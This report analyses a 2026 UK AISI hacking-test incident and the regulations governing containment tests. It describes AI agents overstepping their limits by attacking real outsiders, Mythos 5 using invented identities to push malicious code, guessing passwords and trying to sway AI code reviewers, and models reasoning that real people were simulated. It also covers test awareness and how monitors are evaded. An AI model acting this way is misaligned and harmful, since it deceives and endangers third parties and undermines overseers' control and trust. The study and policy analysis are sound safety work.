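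The institute gave the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools and partly because a capable human attacker would have it. It also switched off cyber classifiers, the developers' filters against dangerous hacking work. Both choices were standard in its hacking tests. A sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and none of the agents tried to break out.

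Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

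The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Detection took three days because the institute had no monitor on the tests themselves.

Some agents had faulty instructions that prohibited using the network they needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with this fault. Agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the fault can't be the whole explanation. The instructions did not prohibit deceiving people or using the open internet, because the institute had not thought such prohibitions necessary for models with alignment training.

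Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but the runs were not all independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left. An early breach may therefore have made later ones more likely.

### Replaying the attack with different facts

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggests that it took them for characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. If the model had simply been mistaken, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

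A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent on a long task regularly replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, changed some of the facts in it and let the model continue. A simulator without internet access generated the outside world's replies, so the model could not reach a real person.

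The original summary had described real people as simulated, and the researchers corrected this in every run. They then added up to sixteen clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, that the agent was on the live internet and that an attack would have real consequences. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all sixteen, for a total of 225 runs per model. The ten models continued the attack, or only prepared for one, in 42% of runs.

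The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all sixteen, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, so the true rate from that starting point is probably at least 89%. But when asked, the model correctly answered more often than not, with about four clarifications, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope.

Sixteen facts had failed to prevent the attacks, but adding an explicit instruction not to attack cut them to 3 runs out of 25. That is still worrying, though the instruction was in the model's own notes, and operators usually state such limits in the prompt.

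The notes also still contained the plan of attack, so the experiment tests whether new facts stop an attack that is already under way. The same facts might have had more effect at the beginning. XenoSpectrum's account of the two organisations' analyses supports this, reporting that attacks were less common when the model recognised the harm early but almost never stopped once they had begun. A direct statement that a system was on the public internet did stop Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replay of an earlier incident. The two incidents differ in too many ways to tell why such a statement worked in only one of them.

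The researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't explain this trend. A second model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during 25 of these runs and judged that the evidence supported a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in only one run and weighed against it in 18.

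Some of the model's reasons were plainly bad. In 12% of its answers, it treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation, although the date was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. The researchers think the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it finish the task. Anthropic had concluded the same about its own incidents in September.

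Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on what the models are asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

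### A hundred new scenarios

Replaying one incident can't show how common the behaviour is, so Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts. The table gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not try.

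| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going further |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
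| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to be difficult, so it might attack where the obstacles were smaller. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model reached its context limit before the test was over.

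A model that recognises a test can behave better than it otherwise would, but it may also attack more freely if it thinks the scenario is simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Its 32% figure is therefore hard to interpret. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that the model attacked more often than the two earlier OpenAI models.

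Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models considered this much more often and attacked far less, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

### Anthropic's account of the same incident

Anthropic and the institute shared transcripts and discussed their findings, then published separately written analyses on 23 October. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

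According to XenoSpectrum's summary, Anthropic also reviewed the other eight runs and found that Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of them. In five, it expected AI programs to review its code and tried to influence them. Anthropic rated the main case about as serious as the earlier one in which Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, although this time the model stayed somewhat closer to its task by trying permitted methods first.

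Anthropic and the institute both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models did much better. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested.

The published evidence doesn't settle this, because both the training and the awareness of being tested changed from one model to the next. If testers removed every clue that it was in a test and Opus 5.5 still never attacked, Anthropic's explanation would be much stronger. Each organisation also has something at stake, since Anthropic trained the model and the institute built the environment. The institute is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

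In its October summary, AISI (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

### What changes when testers remove a safeguard

Like OpenAI, the institute switched off the classifiers to see the models' full ability. But the classifiers also helped protect outsiders from the models, and the institute did not replace them with anything comparable. The sandbox protected only the institute's own systems from the agents. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets.

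The test therefore became an unplanned containment test of an unusually weak control setup. Nobody ran the comparison with Mythos 5's filters on, so the figure of nine runs in 43 does not estimate how the model would behave with them on, or show that they would have stopped the attacks.

How far the result applies also depends on the user. The institute points out that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that customers Anthropic invites to use Mythos 5 for defensive security work get it without the classifiers in Fable 5, the generally available version. Their deployments may be closer to the test than an ordinary user's.

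A test record should name what replaces each safeguard the testers remove. If the payments firm switches off its blocking program so that the red team can work freely, it might write that the test network has no route to the outside. The institute followed the same principle in its later simulations. It left GPT-6 Astra's classifiers off, but it could let the model attempt anything because every reply from outside was invented.

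Testers should also record whether the model believes the scene is real. They can note what the prompt said about this and whether it was true. They should also check the agent's own summaries, which in July carried the false description of the maintainer from one stage to the next. Mythos 5's answers changed as its attack went on, so testers need to ask the model at several points, preferably in separate copies of the run so that the question doesn't influence what the agent does next.

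A model's recorded belief that it is in a simulation doesn't excuse its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the scene as simulated. At the payments firm, for example, an agent could copy real customer records because it thinks they are invented.

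### Realism against harm to outsiders

The case for live access is that real attackers have it. An agent in a closed network can't look up a recent software flaw or fetch an unusual tool, so its score may understate what it could do for a criminal. Simulations have their own weakness, as GPT-6 Astra's 89% shows. The live test also revealed autonomy and deception that the institute had not anticipated and had never before seen so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

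The case against allowing internet access is that strangers bear the risk. European banks also let testers attack live systems, but those systems belong to the bank, which has accepted the risk. The software maintainer had not agreed to the test and did not know about it. The institute could stop its own machines within an hour, but it could not have recalled malicious code once other people had installed it. It also needed help from GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind.

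The objection seems to rule out unrestricted access, especially since the agents' stated need was only to download tools. An approved list of sites or a local copy of a software library would mostly have met that need, and neither requires the ability to open accounts or write to people. Restricting access in this way makes the test less realistic, because it can no longer show which unexpected routes an agent would find on the open internet. Testers could build some of those routes into a simulation, with invented maintainers who can refuse or be fooled.

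The institute had weighed this trade-off for earlier models and accepted the risk, but it says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable. A test plan could prevent such a delay by giving each such permission an expiry date, or by requiring a new decision for every new model.

After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute has since tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. The institute had also promised extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and had searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for cases it might have missed.

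The institute then resumed most of its testing. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the institute had built. The institute can evidently still measure advanced hacking skill under its new rules, but it will need harder networks to find the models' limits.

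## What laws and company commitments require of such tests

AI companies write most of their own rules for testing containment. As of December 2026, the EU and California impose legal duties on developers of the most capable models concerning the risk that a model escapes human control, but both let the developer choose most of the test settings. The UK institute tightened its own testing rules after the July incident.

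### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. One way to meet those duties is to sign the accompanying code of practice, which is voluntary. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code relevant to containment, and its drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. It requires signatories to assess four named risks, including loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

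The code requires signatories to test whether their safeguards hold "under adversarial pressure". Its two examples are jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains a model further to remove its restraints. Both are mainly ways for people to misuse a model. The more a company relies on its safeguards to judge the risk acceptable, the more thorough the test must be. In April, Anthropic's safeguards were weak against three of its six pathways to harm, so its argument for those three relied mostly on the model's good character. Read literally, the code would require the least testing of safeguards for those three pathways, which is an odd result for containment.

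The rules on elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities, only partly suit containment tests. They require the tester to draw out at least as much ability as the relevant misusers could, a standard that does not help when the attacker is the model itself. Two other requirements do suit containment tests. The tester must match the tools and software that the model will have in use, and must try to prevent it from deliberately underperforming.

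Evaluations must also be accurate, reproducible and informative about behaviour outside the test. A company can support the last requirement by documenting the test environment and how it differs from real use. The code doesn't explicitly require anyone to check that this description is true, and a false description was the problem in Anthropic's hacking tests.

The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, including design, debugging and analysis. The payments firm's fifteen days of attacks would leave one week for everything else. Tests of European banks under DORA allow at least twelve weeks for the attack alone.

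The code is most specific about human attackers from outside. Companies must protect their models against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who have no existing access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million. This is close to a nuclear regulator's design basis threat. The code also counts AI models among the possible insiders, and it calls for sandboxes to stop them escaping and checks for tampering with training data. But it doesn't specify how capable these models are, how many copies are running or what information they have about the safeguards. Companies must carry out frequent red-teaming of network and physical access "as appropriate", but the code doesn't require anyone to take the role of the AI model in these tests.

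A signatory generally must use outside evaluators that are independent of it in finances, operations and management. A small evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would presumably not qualify. If the signatory searches early and finds no suitable evaluators, it can go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must usually give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. That limit covers models on the market, so it would not help Transluce publish findings about OpenAI's internal-only models.

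The full assessment is also due before a model goes on the market. During development, companies must keep assessing risk, but they can use lighter evaluations that need not meet the quality standards. A model used only inside the company may therefore never undergo a full assessment, even if it has more access to the company's systems than any released model.

The company must report the results to the European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The public gets at most a summary. The report must describe how the company ran and scored each evaluation, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and what access outside evaluators had. It must also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If 1% of the transcripts showed a breach, five samples would include one only about 5% of the time. The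 company must also supply any transcript that it judges to materially affect its understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

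### California and New York

California's law is narrower on testing but more direct about internal use. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also describe how the company uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work.

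The law requires a company to describe its approach but sets no minimum standard for that approach. A company could satisfy the law with a framework that promised a two-day exercise by its own staff, as long as it held the exercise and did not mislead anyone about it.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. When the company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

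A company has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, so a red team that fools a monitor in a containment test does not trigger a report. This is sensible, because companies might otherwise avoid running difficult tests. Incidents like those in the summer of 2026 are harder to classify. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion might not apply to agents that escaped from the sandbox. The duty to report would still depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much the risk had risen.

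The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Because violations include failing to follow the company's own framework, companies have a reason to make vague commitments. A promise of "appropriate monitoring" is much harder to break than a promise that the company's monitors will flag 95% of red-team attacks, which the state can check.

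New York's RAISE Act, signed in its final version by Governor Kathy Hochul in March 2026, imposes no duties until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk expects it to require disclosures, published frameworks and incident reports. Fines will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's financial regulator will have the power to make rules. New York could therefore later set more specific testing requirements than California.

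The table compares the two sets of rules now in force.

| Question | EU code | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test environment | Tools must match expected use | Company decides |
| Safeguards in scope | Depends on how far the company relies on them | Company decides |
| Red team's knowledge and retries | Company decides | Company decides |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Company decides |
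| What counts as failure | Company sets its own measurable risk levels | Company sets its own thresholds |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Company describes how it uses them |
| Who sees the result | AI Office in full, public in summary | State office and public, both in summary |
| Possible consequence of a breach | Demands for information or access, recall | Up to $1 million per violation |

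### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the baseline requirements of both the EU code and SB 53, shows how little these rules make a company specify about containment. It applies to models released outside the company, but only "in some cases" to internal models that might evade oversight.

OpenAI's framework has three risk tiers for loss of control, most of which the company calls exploratory. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade many methods of detection and insert code flaws that survive expert review. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. Both tiers depend on what the monitors can catch, so a containment test would be a natural way to find out whether a model had reached either one. OpenAI commits to evaluating its safeguards, sandboxing its models and restricting their outgoing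 connections by default. But it doesn't specify a minimum detection rate for its monitors, or what a red team may know and retry. It says it "may" ask outsiders to stress-test the safeguards of a model approaching a new tier. Some of the practices in OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework go beyond what the law requires.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps across the industry. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting what their competitors already do.

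Among other things, Stelling and colleagues looked for two measurable thresholds: a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous a model is, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If a model crosses the first, the safeguards must reach the second, or the company should pause development or deployment until they do.

For example, a company might promise that if a model completes more than 3% of hidden tasks unnoticed, the company will pause until its monitors flag at least 95% of recordings of such tasks. These thresholds are invented, but Anthropic's April figures for Mythos Preview, about 3.8% and 93%, come from comparable tests. Under the invented rule, Anthropic would have had to pause until it improved the monitor, but publishing the figures did not commit it to do so.

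The median company score was 17% on the part of the study that covers these thresholds, risk analysis and evaluation. Even a combination of the best practices would have scored only 39%, the lowest such score among the study's four parts. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found that safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and that companies typically described open research directions instead.

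These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with good safeguards and a vague framework would score badly. The benchmark also comes from an earlier proposal co-written by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors. A reader who thinks nuclear power is the wrong model for AI could reasonably discount the totals, but the finding about missing thresholds is harder to dismiss because anyone can check whether a framework contains a number.

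The study predates Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, which give far more detail about the testing of its monitors. Google DeepMind's advice to attack the assumptions behind a safety case appeared in a research paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among companies' shared intentions but notes that some policies differ substantially.

### The White House accord

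On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They agreed to set up "robust internal controls" and to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A committee of each company's board will evaluate the auditors' reports. The signatories left open whether these steps might later become law.

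Whether the controls work is close to what a containment test measures, and closer than most of what OpenAI's embedded assessors have agreed to examine. But an auditor could also assess this by reading policies and interviewing staff, without attacking the controls.

The companies have since agreed on dates, reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The auditor will therefore probably start work before the company has finished writing the standards. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, and the commitments remain voluntary.

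### Should the law fix the test settings?

If each company chooses its own red team, counting rule and definition of failure, outsiders cannot compare the results, and a company can publish whichever success rate looks best. Fixing these choices for all companies would prevent both problems. It would also make it harder for companies to relax their standards together, which Stelling and colleagues think could happen because several measure their risk against that of competitors.

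A fixed test would also make enforcement easier, because an inspector could rerun it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations.

One argument against prescribing a fixed test is that the methods are still new. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and notes that most AI-specific standards were written for narrower systems. A specification drafted a few years ago might well have been written for a single agent working alone, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face together. Developers could also tune their monitors to the attacks in a fixed test and miss other attacks.

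Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an evidence dilemma in which regulating too early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave society exposed. They defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first, because it lets companies design their own practices and gives the government ways to verify the companies' claims. They also think California needs a stronger evaluation system and fuller reporting of serious incidents. One of them now works at Anthropic, which the law covers, and another works at Transluce.

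The methods are still new, which is a good reason not to write a pass mark or a particular attacker into law, but a much weaker reason to let companies decide what to disclose. A law could require every developer to state its counting rule, the red team's permissions and how it verified the sandbox, without dictating any of them. The EU's reports already contain some of this information, but the public does not see them in full. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a common standard for reports on internal use that would satisfy three sets of rules.

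Some members of the US Congress want to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use and require models to meet government standards. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. MONITOR would require approval before a model's release, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

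Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. A test specification written when the bill passed could be out of date before any company had to follow it, so the regulator would need the power to revise the test settings without going back to Congress.
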